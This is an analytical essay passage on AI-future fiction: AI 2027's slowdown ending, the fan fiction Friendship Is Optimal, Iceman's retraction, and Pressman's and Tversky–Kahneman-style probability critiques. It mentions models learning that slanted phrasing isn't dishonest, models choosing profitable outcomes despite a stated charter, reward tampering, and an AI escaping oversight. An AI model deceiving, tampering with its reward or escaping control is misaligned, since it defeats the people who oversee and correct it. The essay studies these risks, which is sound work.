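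OpenBrain's researchers had about six months to get from the vote to a superintelligence, and the new plan gives people roughly twenty times as long. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the plan a "wish list" in *Introducing Plan A*. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

### Friendship Is Optimal and its exact goal

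*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a *My Little Pony* fan fiction by the pseudonymous author Iceman, is much clearer about its AI's goal than the Culture novels are. His summary, which appears on LessWrong alongside *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), describes CelestAI, an optimizer whose makers wrote it to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies".

That instruction protects people in some ways, since CelestAI can't neglect what they value. But CelestAI is equally bound by the part about ponies, so it copies people's minds into a world it runs, where they live on as ponies. It also creates a circle of new friends for each of them. These friends are full people who matter as much as the former humans do, yet each exists only to be good company for one of them. John David Pressman, who wrote about the story in November 2025, suspects that CelestAI invents these friends because most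 people would resent having to look at a being better than themselves all day.

The story has simple answers to all three questions. CelestAI has its values because somebody wrote them down. It keeps them because it has a reason not to let its goal change, as Bostrom's sand-counting agent does. Anyone who can read the instruction knows what CelestAI is trying to do, so the danger comes entirely from how the instruction is worded.

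Readers who know the goal still disagree about the result. The essayist Gwern reports that they split evenly between calling it a utopia and a horrifying dystopia. A typical reader thought it would be hell, but better than our world. Pressman thinks the story, although nominally horror, mainly makes people want to live in its world.

#### Why Iceman withdrew it as a forecast

In November 2023 Iceman published a retraction, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. By Pressman's account, Iceman argues that language models are nothing like CelestAI because they learn human values from text and don't have the kind of utility function that Yudkowsky's theories predicted. A utility function is a single measure that an agent tries to maximize. If Iceman is right, nobody has to write down a perfect definition of what people want, and no machine will destroy the world by pursuing a bad one.

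Iceman also rejects the fear that training could create an inner agent with its own aims. He sees no theoretical reason to expect one, because training adjusts the whole network towards the objective. He asks whether anyone would have thought of the idea if Yudkowsky and others had never spread the word "alignment". He is still proud of the story and calls it a great setting to write in.

He has a good point about the wording, since someone who asked a modern language model to make people happy wouldn't first have to define happiness. A LessWrong essay, *Alignment is proven tractable*, similarly argues that much of the older writing assumed people couldn't convey their values to a computer at all, and that now they partly can. But it also stresses that a problem can be tractable without being solved.

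Iceman's argument covers only some of the ways training can fail. Training can also fail without an inner agent if the objective itself rewards the wrong thing. The models in *AI 2027* also learn from human text, and they understand ideas like virtue about as well as people do. They go wrong later, when training on difficult tasks teaches them that convenient phrasing doesn't count as dishonest. Something similar happened on a small scale in Baines and colleagues' experiments, where models quoted an egalitarian charter and then chose the profitable crew.

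Pressman calls the retraction premature, although he agrees with much of it. He thinks different models tend to learn similar pictures of the world, and he doubts that the first general AIs will pursue a single absurd goal. But he argues, much as Bostrom did, that a machine's picture of the world doesn't determine its goal. A company could connect a powerful planner to a model that understands people very well, and then give the planner a stupid goal. A machine with such a goal might never have managed to invent itself, but the company's engineers would do that for it.

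Pressman also expects a strong planner that only wants a high reward to discover that tampering with the reward is easier than earning it. He bases his suggested remedy on how people treat heroin. Most people could get it but don't, because they have learned in advance to fear its effects. He would start an AI on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so that it learned early that cheating ruins its longer plans. This is a guess about where good values might come from, but researchers could test it.

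### The cost of detail

Yudkowsky's warning about futures with many features also applies to explanations with many steps, because each step can fail. In *AI 2027*, the committee has to vote to slow down, and the researchers have to be able to read what Safer-1 is really thinking. They then have to find training that gives Safer-2 good goals, Safer-2 has to oversee Safer-3 properly, and this oversight has to keep working up to superintelligence. As an invented example, if each of these five steps had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five succeed would be 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33 per cent. It would be about 77 per cent if each step had a 95 per cent chance, and about 3 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance.

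Not every detail matters this much. An entry in the 2022 contest listed 48 events, two a year for 24 years. If each had a 95 per cent chance of happening given the ones before, the chance of all 48 happening would be under 9 per cent. But most of them could fail to happen without making the AI dangerous, whereas in *AI 2027*, a failure in one of the five steps could be enough to bring back the disaster.

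Adding detail to a story can't make it more likely, but people often feel that it does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error, the conjunction fallacy, in 1983. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave it a higher probability. But the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

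A reader might similarly dismiss the bare claim that superintelligence will turn out well, but find it more believable after reading about Safer-1, Safer-2 and the committee. Yet that story describes only one way it could turn out well, so the story can't be more likely than the bare claim.

MIRI's critic finds a related problem with Kokotajlo and colleagues' method. They chose the most plausible next step each time, which left out wars, terrorist attacks and scandals and made the story unrealistically smooth. Adding a few strange events would make it more lifelike, but those particular events probably wouldn't happen, so even the most likely single story can be unlikely.

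Multiplying probabilities can mislead people too. Pressman estimated the probability that machines which replaced humanity would be beings we could value. He gave separate odds, ranging from 80 to 99 per cent, that they would be conscious, that there would be more than one of them, and that they would care about each other, get bored, avoid tampering with their own rewards, and keep learning. Multiplied together, these odds came to about 46 per cent, which he lowered to a third because he hadn't listed everything that matters.

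Then he multiplied the probabilities of failure to estimate the chance that nothing of value would survive, and got about one in 2.5 million. He admitted that this seemed a little extreme. Like the earlier calculation about Minds correcting one another, it treats the failures as unrelated, though a single flaw in training could cause them all. The 33 per cent figure doesn't have this problem, because the probability for each step assumes the earlier steps succeeded. But it applies only to that route, and there may be others.

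### Whether an explained route helps

A story that explains how its AI turned out as it did is useful even when the explanation is wrong, because readers can find the mistake. MIRI's critic could point to the moment when Agent-4 should have escaped. Iceman could compare CelestAI with real language models and withdraw his forecast. BorisTheBrave had no such account of the Minds, so he had to reconstruct their history from the Culture's birth rate and his memory of a few rogue ships.

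Stories like these can give false assurance, because a method that works in a story can look like one that somebody has tried. Warnings may not prevent this, as some of Bostrom's readers showed. The other ending of *AI 2027* is a better safeguard than a warning, because someone who reads both endings can hardly conclude that good AI happens by itself. Both start with the same company, the same misaligned machine and the same leaked memo. If two members of the committee had voted differently, there would have been no majority for slowing down.

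Banks describes no method that a reader could mistake for instructions, which is some advantage, but Segal still found in the novels a reason to give up control of AI. Someone about to build a powerful AI would learn more from the slower ending of *AI 2027*, even if its method turned out not to work. They would at least learn that they need a way to read the AI's reasoning and a check that still works when the AI is more intelligent than they are. The story leaves its researchers unsure about Safer-4, although it could have given them a perfect check.
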